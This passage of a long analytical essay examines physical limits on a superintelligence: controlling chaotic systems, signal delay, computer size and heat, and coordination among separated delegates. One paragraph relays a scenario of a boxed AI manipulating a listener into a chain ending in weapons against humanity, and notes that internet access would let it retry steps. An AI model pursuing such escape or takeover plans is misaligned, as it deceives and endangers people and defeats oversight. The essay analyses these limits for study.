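where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the positive Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which errors grow in each unstable direction. Dividing by ln 2 converts these rates into doublings per second. Each time the uncertainty doubles, the controller needs one more yes-or-no answer to halve it again.

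For the metre-long rod, the growth rate is the square root of gravity divided by length, or about 3.13 per second. Dividing by 0.693 gives 4.5 bits per second. In principle, the controller could keep the rod up if it received slightly more than one bit, such as whether the rod is leaning left or right, every 0.22 seconds. With less information than that, the rod will eventually fall, even if the controller is a superintelligence.

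Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit that applies to any controller. For each bit of information a controller gathers about a system, it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without observing the system. More intelligence can help an agent use its information more fully, but it can't raise this limit.

An agent may need less information if it only has to keep a chaotic system inside a region, not on a particular path. In *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, Kawan (2020) found that the controller must receive information at a rate at least equal to the system's total instability minus the part that never drives it out of the region. Keeping the system on a single periodic orbit takes the full rate, because all of the instability pushes it off the orbit. If the region contains an attractor,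 the controller may need no information once the system has been drawn in. Gently stirred coffee, for example, swirls unpredictably but stays in the cup without anyone monitoring it.

The required rates are often low. For each unstable direction, the theorem requires only two or three bits per second for a brain during an epileptic seizure, and 100 to 200 for the guinea pig neurons. A cheap cable could carry that much, but a controller would also need instruments to measure those directions and act on them.

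AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must respond faster than the Lyapunov time, and its signal must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. AI Impacts infers from the second condition that people may be impossible to control completely, because correcting for the jostling of atoms would require atomic-scale inputs inside the brain.

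This condition seems too strict. Atoms also jostle in a laser or a magnetic ribbon, and experimenters controlled both without manipulating individual atoms. A controller can wait until a deviation is large enough to measure, as long as it is still small enough to correct. A better reason to doubt that anyone could completely control a brain is that it has billions of neurons and probably a great many unstable directions, most of which no existing instrument can reach.

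### Could anyone steer the weather?

To steer the weather, an agent would need sensors that detect deviations while they are small, actuators that can act in the directions in which errors grow, and enough force to reverse the deviations. It would also have to keep sensing and acting throughout.

Sensors are the most advanced part, since weather forecasters already use satellites and ground stations worldwide. Sending the data would not be the main difficulty either. Suppose that every square kilometre of the Earth's surface had one unstable direction, in which uncertainty doubled every hour. The surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so the theorem would require about 140,000 bits per second, much less than an ordinary home internet connection carries. The real figure is surely far higher, because the air has many layers and small eddies change within minutes, but even a thousand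 times as much data would be easy to transmit.

The tools for changing the weather are much further behind. AI Impacts calls the weather partly controllable, for example by cloud seeding, and adds that anyone controlling it would have to adjust their inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. Cloud seeding releases particles on which droplets or ice crystals can form. It can work only on suitable existing clouds, and nobody uses it to steer large storms.

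Chaos is harder to control in the atmosphere than in simulations like Bradley's. The Lorenz system in that example has three variables, and the controller switches a setting that affects the whole system at once, which is not possible in the atmosphere. According to the *Controlling Chaos* lecture notes, a single control can be enough for a system with several unstable directions if it affects all of them. But a push on the air over Brazil takes days to affect the weather in Japan, and by then errors in the clouds over Japan have doubled many times. An agent would therefore need actuators in a great many places.

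To use the butterfly effect to control the weather with less force, an agent would have to know the state of the air about as precisely as its nudges change it. If a nudge is much smaller than the agent's uncertainty, the agent can't predict the outcome with or without it. Branwen reasons that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere must be able to stop one. This may be true, but the agent would need that precision to find the right flap.

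The prediction horizon therefore limits how much force an agent can save. Errors in the position of a storm system double about every three days, so a deliberate shift made 12 days early would grow about sixteenfold. To move a storm by 160 kilometres, the agent would have to shift the developing weather system by something like 10 kilometres in the right direction. That is a useful saving, but the agent would still have to move an enormous amount of air, and today's forecasts are barely accurate enough that far ahead for it to know which way to push.

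People don't control large-scale weather today, but this is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could, since people have never built anything like the equipment it would need. Chaos doesn't rule out such control. The bigger obstacles are the number of actuators, the force each would have to apply and the need to coordinate them all.

### Adapting instead of forecasting

An agent can prevent hurricane damage without controlling hurricanes. Branwen suggests changing tax and insurance policy decades ahead so that governments stop subsidising holiday homes on exposed coasts. This requires forecasting how often hurricanes strike a coast, which depends on long-run averages, but not forecasting any particular storm.

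Branwen also cites a 2021 paper by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, who modelled the trade-off between forecasting and adapting. Short forecasts can replace long ones when decision-makers can adjust their plans as they go. If a city needs three days to evacuate, a reliable four-day forecast of a hurricane's path is about as useful for the evacuation as a reliable 30-day one. The extra 26 days of warning help only with preparations that take more than four days.

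How far ahead an agent needs to predict therefore depends on how quickly and cheaply it can change its plans. A shop that restocks every morning needs little more than tomorrow's forecast. A farmer choosing a crop commits to it for a season, and an engineer choosing the height of a dam commits for decades, so neither can rely on a series of short forecasts. They can instead leave a margin for error by planting a hardier crop or building a higher dam. This does not require a better forecast, but it costs money in years when the margin is not needed.

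A superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding options that stay open. It could also avoid some chaotic systems entirely. If one action leads to a reliable reward and another leads into chaos, an agent can take the first without learning anything about the second. Branwen notes that someone who needed a high pinball score could also move the ball with a magnet or reprogram the machine.

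### Where chaos still limits an agent

Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. In the conclusion of their AI Impacts page on AI safety arguments, they give three reasons why chaos may limit a superintelligence less than it first appears to. Many important systems have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether or when they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant to their goal. In some circumstances, a controller can also choose which pattern of chaotic motion a system will follow. They conclude that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

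It suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to make the world less chaotic, because planning is easier when things behave predictably. Traffic engineers, for example, design roads to keep cars flowing smoothly. Solid objects are easier to control than fluids, since an engineer can put a train on rails but can't fully constrain the motion of air or water.

The chaos argument is strongest against plans that nobody can correct once they have begun. AI Impacts describes a story people tell about an AI confined to a box. The AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons against humanity. The AI would have to forecast every step accurately, and the chain would almost certainly include a chaotic system that it could neither observe nor correct. An AI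 with internet access could instead check the result of each step and try again if it failed.

Other agents can also make control harder. An opponent who is closer to the system and reacts faster can cancel a nudge before it grows. If an opponent bases decisions on a private source of randomness, such as a coin toss, the controller cannot predict those decisions. A superintelligence could still prevail by acting more forcefully or preparing for every outcome, but it could no longer rely on tiny, well-timed nudges.

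Control also depends on how far the agent is from its instruments. With millimetre measurements, a delay of 2.2 seconds made it impossible to balance the metre-long rod, and a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. A controller on Earth therefore could not keep the rod upright on the Moon if gravity there were as strong as Earth's. Lunar gravity is actually a sixth as strong, so the lean would double about every 0.54 seconds, and the top would still drift by several centimetres. To balance anything that goes off balance much faster, the controller would have to leave the decisions to a machine on the Moon.

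## Why can a mind not act everywhere from one place?

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The table gives the shortest possible round-trip time for a signal to several places, and how much thinking an agent could do in that time if it thought a million times faster than a person.

| Destination | Distance | Round trip | Wait in human thinking time |
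|---|---|---|---|
| Other side of a chip | 3 cm | 0.2 nanoseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Far end of a data centre | 300 m | 2 microseconds | 2 seconds |
| Far side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | A day and a half |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds | A month |
| Mars, at its average distance | 225 million km | 25 minutes | 48 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 light years | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

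The factor of a million in the last column comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Fast neurons don't guarantee an equally fast mind, so that column is only an illustration. An agent a thousand times faster than a person would wait the equivalent of two minutes for an answer from the far side of the Earth.

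Real delays are longer because light in optical fibre travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum (Sandberg 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*). A cable to the far side of the Earth would therefore add at least 0.06 seconds to the round trip.

### Fast computers have to be small

Signals also take time to cross a computer. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared that time with the time the computer needs for one step:

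*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step)

If *S* is 1,000, each part of the computer can complete 1,000 steps while it waits for a signal from the other side. For the human brain, *S* is about 1, since nerve signals cross its 10 centimetres in roughly the millisecond that a neuron takes to fire. Sandberg estimated that *S* was between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) reported that a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock period. The cause was slow wiring rather than the speed of light, since light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip.

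The speed of light limits larger machines. Light takes about 3,000 of those cycles to cross a 300-metre data centre. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) concludes that even computers orders of magnitude denser than today's would soon reach this limit on tasks such as the fast Fourier transform, in which every result depends on all the data.

Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays slowed it down, because the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act. By the same reasoning, a mind of that design running a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres.

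Adding processors doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. A neural network processes data layer by layer and learns from one batch of examples at a time, and its chips have to exchange data throughout. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated that with technology like that of 2024, the resulting delays would limit a three-month training run to about 10³¹ operations, which they called a latency wall. Larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers would raise this limit.

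### What pushes computers to spread out

Heat is the main reason not to pack a large computer into a small space. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If a sphere generates *P* watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface, its largest possible radius is

*r* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*

where *T* is the highest temperature it can stand and σ is a physical constant. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, works this out for a temperature of 3,600 kelvin, about the most that ordinary matter can survive. A sphere that generated 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly as much as a modern processor, could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. With the power density of a human brain, it could reach 2 kilometres.

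A machine that runs more slowly can be much larger. In one design from the post, cutting the speed to 3% reduces the heat a thousandfold, so the radius can grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine would do about 30 million times as much computing, but a signal would take a thousand times as long to cross it.

Better cooling helps, but *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) derives a limit that takes both cooling and power supply into account. The computing rate of an ordinary machine can grow only as fast as its surface area. Doubling the machine's width multiplies its volume by eight but its computing rate by at most four, so eight separate machines of the original size would do at least twice as much as the enlarged one. For reversible computers, which avoid most of the heat by not erasing information, the limit is a factor of 5.7 instead of four.

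Memory takes up space too. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recommends a compact computer for work that has to happen in sequence, and a larger one for work that needs a lot of memory or divides easily into parallel parts.

Sandberg's imaginary computer Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Each of its processing nodes is 0.3 millimetres wide, so a signal can cross it in one step, which lasts a trillionth of a second. A message between distant nodes takes about 40 billion steps. Each node has 100 links and only one in a hundred is long, but the long links fill almost the whole sphere. The nodes would form a surface layer about 1,350 metres thick.

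AI companies already face a milder version of this trade-off, mainly because of limited electricity. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 processors in several buildings, because a single site can't get enough power. Nearly all messages within a building arrive in under 40 microseconds, compared with 85 between buildings. Meta keeps the processors that exchange data most intensively in one zone of one building. Groups of processors in different buildings train on different data and combine their results, so only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings.

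Much longer distances seem feasible for this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about 5 seconds, while a signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power, because it is simpler to run.

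### When delay meets chaos

Suppose a sensor beside an unstable process reports to a distant controller, which sends back a command. When the command arrives, the measurement behind it is one round trip *T* old. Any error in it has grown by a factor of

exp(*T*/*L*)

where *L* is the Lyapunov time of the process. If *L* is half a second, roughly the value for a brain during an epileptic seizure, the factor is about 1.3 for a controller on the far side of the Earth and about 170 for one on the Moon. From Mars, at its average distance, the factor would have about 1,300 digits. The measurement would be worthless long before the command arrived.

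Faster processes are hard to control even from elsewhere on Earth. For the guinea pig neurons described earlier, the errors of a controller on the far side of the planet would grow by a factor of 10,000 to 100 million.

More precise measurements can make up for some of the distance. If the controller can tolerate errors that grow by a factor *A*, it can be at most

(*cL*/2) × ln *A*

away, where *c* is the speed of light. With a Lyapunov time of half a second, measuring ten times more precisely allows the controller to be about 170,000 kilometres further away. For the guinea pig neurons, it adds only 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

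Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, proved a similar limit for a person balancing a stick. In the worst case, feedback amplifies measurement errors by at least exp(τ*p*), where τ is the delay between seeing and acting and *p* is the rate at which a lean grows. With a typical human delay of about 0.3 seconds, the amplification is at least 2.6 for a one-metre stick with its weight at the top and about 20 for a ten-centimetre one, so the shorter stick is much harder to balance. A superintelligence with human eyes and nerves would face the same minimum, because the result doesn't depend on how the brain makes its decisions.

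Leong and Doyle also describe a way to see the effect of delay without equipment. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand looks blurred. If you instead hold your hand still and shake your head at the same speed, the hand looks much sharper. The same muscles move the eyes both times, but when the head moves, a fast reflex driven by the inner ear controls them, and when the hand moves, they depend on slower visual processing.

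Some controllers fail well before they reach this limit. Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, studied the OGY method of controlling chaos with small nudges. Without changes, the method works only if the delay is shorter than the Lyapunov time. Control fails if deviations at least double each cycle when measurements arrive one cycle late, or grow by at least 25% per cycle when measurements arrive four cycles late. A controller that keeps track of its own recent nudges can overcome this problem and cope with longer delays, but any error in the original measurement still grows while the signals travel.

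Delay can matter even on a laboratory bench. *Controlling Fast Chaos in Delay Dynamical Systems* describes a light-based device that behaved chaotically within nanoseconds. The fastest chaos controller on record was much too slow for it, with a delay of 4.4 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 1.3 metres. The researchers still controlled the device by measuring its signal at one point and applying the correction at another, so the controller could respond while the signal travelled through the device. Most unstable processes don't allow this extra time.

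### The cost of sending everything to the centre

A distant controller also needs enough bandwidth, which is the amount of data a connection can carry each second. Companies can add bandwidth by laying more cables, but more cables don't reduce the minimum delay set by the speed of light.

The data-rate theorem implies that a controller may need only a few bits per second to hold a process steady. But if nothing at the site can work out which bits the controller needs, the site has to send all its raw data to the centre.

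A mind in one place may need to receive an enormous amount of raw data. In *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult*, Soto gives the example of a superintelligence that controls people by making individual neurons fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so reporting every millisecond whether each had fired would take 86 trillion bits per second. Epoch AI puts the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, at 200 trillion bits per second, enough for two brains. If each neuron fired about once a second, compression could reduce the data to roughly a hundredth, but eight billion brains would still need about 40 million such cables. A computer beside each brain could instead analyse the activity there and send a short summary.

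Most tasks need far less detail than this, but limited bandwidth already affects how people train AI. With ordinary home internet connections and the simplest method of sharing updates, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*. Several companies have trained smaller models over the internet by greatly reducing the data the computers exchange.

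High bandwidth is also harder to maintain over longer distances. Google wants to put AI processors on satellites because a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) explains that the satellites would have to fly within kilometres of each other or closer, because the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance. In the example design, 81 satellites fly in a cluster with a one-kilometre radius. At Mars's average distance from Earth, the same equipment would receive about 50 million billion times less power than at one kilometre.

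### How much can stay in one place?

Many processes change so slowly that delay hardly matters. A signal takes at most about 48 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and back, and errors in the position of a storm system on Earth would grow by less than 1% in that time. A controller on Mars would have far more trouble with individual clouds, which change much faster.

Other tasks can wait for instructions. NASA can't steer its Mars rovers in real time, so planners on Earth send each rover a route, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. The Perseverance rover can avoid rocks on the way without help. In December 2025, it drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that AI models had planned (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). This works because a parked rover is stable. The small helicopter that accompanied Perseverance had to balance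 itself in flight, because it would have crashed long before a correction arrived from Earth.

One general answer to the problem of distance may be to do what rovers do, keeping the plans at the centre and putting simple reflexes where they are needed. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* objects that a widely spread mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. Sandberg points out that human brains already work this way. Fast, specialised parts handle most perception and movement while slower parts direct them, and people still feel that they have a single mind. He suggests that much larger minds could add more such levels. This seems right for actions that a simple rule can handle, but it helps less when a fast decision is also complicated, such as how to respond to an opponent's unexpected move, because the local part then needs good judgement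 of its own.

On Earth, an agent could probably do much of what it wants from a single site. A signal can travel through fibre to the far side of the planet and back in about 0.2 seconds, less than the 0.3 seconds a person typically takes to see a leaning stick and correct it. If the agent thought quickly enough, it could respond to people anywhere on Earth faster than someone standing next to them could. It could negotiate, write software or manage a company from one building, if the building had enough power and network capacity.

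A distant mind would be at a disadvantage against a machine nearby. Sandberg's 2018 paper notes that in financial markets the fastest trader can take all the gains, and a program beside the exchange could respond thousands of times before a message arrived from another continent. Fast physical processes also need a controller nearby. If a correction is needed within a millisecond, the controller can be at most 150 kilometres away, even if it decides instantly, because signals must travel both ways and cannot exceed the speed of light.

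Beyond Earth, an agent has to leave far more to its delegates. A delegate on Mars might have to handle an emergency for 48 minutes before getting any advice, and one at the nearest star would have to do so for eight and a half years.

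## How hard is it for separated agents with one goal to act well together?

Suppose an agent has delegates in many places, and all of them want exactly what the agent wants. (Keeping their goals the same is a separate problem.) They can still coordinate poorly, because each sees something different and a message may arrive too late to help.

*Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) calls a group of agents with one goal a team and presents it as a particularly simple form of organisation. Its members share interests and beliefs, but each controls different decisions and may have different information.

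Even with a team of only two, the best achievable result can be much worse than a single mind's. Suppose that one delegate on Earth and another on Mars each control a valve. Each site has an alarm that sounds half the time, independently of the other. If both alarms sound, one valve must be open and the other closed. Otherwise, both must be open or both closed. The delegates have one minute to act, which is too short for a message to travel between them.

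No plan the delegates agree on in advance can succeed more than 75% of the time. Suppose a plan works in all three cases with at most one alarm. Then Earth's setting without an alarm matches both of Mars's settings, and Mars's setting without an alarm matches both of Earth's, so all four settings are the same and the plan fails when both alarms sound. A single mind that heard both alarms would never fail. Extra intelligence can't help the delegates, because always leaving the valves open already reaches the 75% limit. Sharing entangled quantum particles would raise the limit to about 85%.

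### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

The best-known argument that no single mind could run everything comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The people who have this knowledge can't easily pass it to a central planner. Statistics leave it out because they combine items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

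That person also needs to know how their decision fits with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and other users buy less. They don't need to know which happened, because they should use less tin either way.

Part of this argument is weaker against a superintelligence than it was against the planners of 1945. Cheap sensors could report every idle machine, and a central computer could use the reports without first reducing them to averages. Hayek also assumed that only individuals know how much they value their own ends, which is not a problem for delegates that share one goal. But his point about change still applies. He thought the main economic problem was adapting quickly to new circumstances, and a distant planner's information is always slightly out of date.

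Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, calculated how much a team gains from short messages like prices. They imagined the managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise total output. A resource manager, who alone knows the total supply of a raw material, divides it among *n* factories. Each factory manager chooses a production technique and knows the local conditions, which are independent of conditions elsewhere.

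In the cheapest scheme that allowed any communication, the resource manager sent out one price and each factory replied with one number, its demand. Groves and Radner found that sending the resource manager full details of every factory would not improve on this. Full communication among all the managers would, but only slightly if the team was large. Let *q* measure how strongly the choice of technique and the amount of material affect each other's value, from 0 (not at all) up to 1. Their model implies that the single exchange misses at most this share of the gain from full communication:

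*q*²/(*n*(1 − *q*²) + *q*²)

If *q*² is 0.5, two factories miss up to a third of the gain, ten miss up to 9% and a hundred miss up to 1%. The result depends on the model's simple quadratic equations, but it shows that a team doesn't always need to share everything its members know. Groves and Radner also found that the best rules would not maximise each factory's profit at any single price, so self-interested managers, unlike programmed delegates, would need special incentives to follow those rules.

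### When an action is also a message

Teams are harder to plan for when one member's action changes what another member sees. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes an early result by Radner for teams whose members each act once on what they have observed. If all random quantities follow bell curves and the loss to be minimized is quadratic, the best strategies are linear, meaning each member multiplies its observations by fixed numbers. Some control theorists thought linear strategies would still be best when members acted in turn.

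Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, proved them wrong with a problem that has only two controllers, *A* and *B*. It starts with a random number *x* drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *A* measures *x* exactly and can add any amount *u* to it, for a penalty of *k*²*u*². *B* measures the new number through random noise with a standard deviation of 1, then subtracts an estimate of that number from it. The square of what remains is a second penalty, and the controllers' shared goal is to minimize the sum of the two.

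In the standard test case, σ is 5 and *k* is 0.2. A single controller that remembered *x* could wait and subtract it exactly, without penalty. But *A* can't tell *B* what *x* is. With linear strategies, *A* can either shrink *x* almost to zero, which takes a lot of effort, or leave it nearly unchanged, so that *B* has to estimate it through the noise. Both options are poor.

In Witsenhausen's strategy, *A* moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. *B* then only has to work out which of the two it is seeing, and the noise almost never hides the answer. *A*'s action therefore also works as a message. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) attributes the two-point strategy's advantage to making the signals easier to tell apart, whereas linear strategies use effort without making the message simpler.

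| Strategy when σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2 | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear strategy | 0.96 |
| Moving *x* to +5 or −5 | 0.40 |
| Best strategy found by computer | 0.17 |
| A single controller that remembers *x* | 0 |

The computer result comes from a comparison in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025). Witsenhausen had already noticed that using more than two target values improved performance, but nobody has found the exact best strategy for this case.

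*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, October 2026) proves when linear strategies are the best. If σ is at most ½, they always are. If σ is 5, they are the best only when *k* is at least 1.98. At *k* = 1.98, the penalty for moving the number is about four times the penalty for leaving an error of the same size. For any smaller *k*, no finite formula made from powers, exponentials and logarithms gives the exact best strategy, and neither does any finite neural network of the usual kinds.

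Lu and Li do not show that approximate strategies cost noticeably more, so the limit may be less severe than it sounds. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, studied versions of the problem in which the noise never exceeds a known size. They showed that using the better of two strategies, a linear one or moving the number to the nearest of several evenly spaced values, always keeps the cost within a constant factor of the minimum. For noise spread evenly over its range, they proved that this factor is below 50. This guarantee is loose, but the best linear strategy alone can cost arbitrarily many times more than the strategy with evenly spaced values.

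Witsenhausen expected such problems to matter most for widely separated control stations with slow, noisy or expensive links, and gave space missions as an example. A superintelligence that designed its own delegates could plan for this by making each delegate's actions easy for the others to interpret.

### Two agents and a perfect plan

Most real tasks take many steps, and the standard model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state that the agents may not see. Each agent chooses an action, and the joint action determines the team's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation. An agent's plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the problem is to find the plans that together give the highest average total reward.

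Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together and would lose time by stopping to talk. They worked out how hard it is to find the best plan when there are fewer steps than states. The table compares their result with earlier results for a single agent.

| Who acts | Class | How the work can grow with the size of the problem |
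|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Time grows like a fixed power of the size |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Memory grows like a fixed power, but known methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents with different partial views | NEXP-complete | A plan can be exponentially long, and finding the best one probably takes doubly exponential time |

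A "complete" problem is as hard as any other in its class. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, where *n* is the problem's size, and doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. When *n* is 10, the first is 1,024 and the second has 309 digits. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve a NEXP-complete problem in time that grows like a fixed power of *n*. They strongly suspect the same of PSPACE-complete problems.

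One reason for the jump is that a single agent can condense everything it has seen into one estimate of the current state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a team generally has no such estimate. Each agent must also consider what the others may have seen, because that determines what the others will do.

Bernstein and colleagues proved the result with a puzzle about tiling a square floor, in which only some kinds of tile can lie next to each other. The environment privately shows each agent one position on the floor, and each agent names a tile for its position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match. If they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. Because neither agent knows the other's position or tile, they can be sure of passing every check only if they have already agreed on a tiling of the whole floor. A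 single agent that saw both positions could usually choose two suitable tiles without such a plan.

The puzzle is hard because a short description can specify a huge floor. With 80 coin flips, the environment can choose two positions on a floor about a million tiles wide. The agents then need a consistent plan for about a trillion tiles, even though each agent names only one tile.

### Counting the plans

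*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives a formula for the number of joint plans. With *o* possible observations, an agent can face (*o*ʰ − 1)/(*o* − 1) situations over *h* steps. If it has *a* actions in each situation, its number of plans is *a* raised to the number of situations. Multiplying the agents' totals gives the number of joint plans. The table shows this number for two agents, each with two actions and two observations.

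| Steps | Situations for each agent | Plans for each agent | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that tested a billion billion plans per second would finish the five-step problem in about 5 seconds, but the six-step problem would take 2.7 trillion years.

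Planning for a team is harder than planning for a single agent because the value of one member's action depends on the other member's whole plan, so a member can't choose the best action for each situation separately. A single agent that saw both observations and chose both actions could do this, working backwards from the last step. Its problem would be easier even though it would have about 10⁵¹ plans over four steps, far more than the team's billion.

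Many teams have structure that makes planning easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and no agent's actions affect another's part of the world or what the other sees. Checking a proposed plan is then quick, though finding the best one may still be slow. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, the problem is only P-complete.

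Copies of one AI system may have another advantage, because it often doesn't matter which copy does which job. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) use this to track only how many agents follow each plan, not which ones. Twelve agents choosing from the same eight plans have about 69 billion joint plans, but only 50,388 when counted this way. For a fixed number of steps, this smaller count grows only as a power of the number of agents, though it still grows extremely fast as steps are added.

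### Agreeing over a bad link

Sometimes the agents already have a good plan and only need to agree on when to start. In the two generals problem, two armies will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send each other. No exchange of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together.

To see why, suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a coordinated attack. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the message before it is unnecessary too, and so on until no messages are left.

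The generals can still make failure very unlikely. If half of all messengers get through and one general sends ten with the same order, the chance that none arrives is about one in a thousand.

In 1985, the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a related result for computers whose messages always arrive eventually but may take any length of time. If even one computer might crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the others will agree on a decision. They can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one, so they might wait for it forever, and if they go on without it they might disagree.

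Engineers avoid this problem by adding random choices or assuming that messages usually arrive within some time limit, and large databases reliably reach agreement this way. The main drawback is delay. If an agreement takes two round trips, computers on opposite sides of the Earth can agree in less than half a second, but agreement between Earth and Mars takes about 50 minutes on average.

### What a very hard problem leaves possible

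Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that agents can be powerful even if the problems they face are computationally hard. Proofs of hardness usually concern methods that find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is extremely hard in the worst case. But people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Deciding who wins from a given position in Go is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, yet machines play far better than people.

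The same reasoning applies to teams. In the tiling puzzle, agents whose plan for a trillion tiles had a few mistakes would almost never fail a check. A few mistakes can do more harm in some other Dec-POMDPs, and in 2003 Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues proved that even guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan is NEXP-hard in the worst case. Still, a superintelligence would rarely need that guarantee. It would need better plans than its rivals, who would face the same difficulty with less computing power.

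Branwen also suggests changing a problem that is too hard. A warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots always know where they are. Similarly, an agent could divide the work so that its delegates rarely affect one another, which would make planning much easier. The result may be somewhat worse, as when two builders work on separate houses to stay out of each other's way.

Choosing a plan for separated agents is hard even when it is done in advance. Bernstein and colleagues measured this difficulty, assuming that one planner chooses every agent's plan beforehand. But planning ahead lets the agents do the difficult work together, before they separate. Amato reports that the most common way to train cooperating AI agents follows this pattern, in that they learn with access to information from the whole team, then each acts on only what it can see.

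Communication helps more. Amato notes that a team with fast, free and perfect communication can pool its observations and use single-agent methods, although the number of joint actions and observations still grows exponentially with the number of agents. The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether Witsenhausen's problem matters in practice, because linear strategies would again be best if *A* and *B* had a perfect and extremely fast link.

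Grover and Sahai replied that no real link is perfect. They report that for any link with limited capacity, signalling through actions in some cases beats the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor. This result is a good reason to keep studying the problem, but it compares signalling with linear strategies, and a superintelligence wouldn't have to use either alone. On Earth, its delegates could usually send one another enough information to act almost as a single agent, if they could wait a fraction of a second for it to arrive.

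None of these replies would help the delegates with the two valves if they had to act within a minute. Their 75% limit comes from missing information, and they already have the best possible plan for the information they have. If they could wait half an hour, each could tell the other whether its alarm had sounded, and they would never fail.

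## How well do teams of AI agents coordinate today?

The proofs about separated agents concern the best plan a team could follow, and real teams may do far worse. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments that divide one goal among several AI agents. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. Most of the experiments also give the same task to a single agent, to measure how much dividing the work helps or hurts.

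### Which tasks split well

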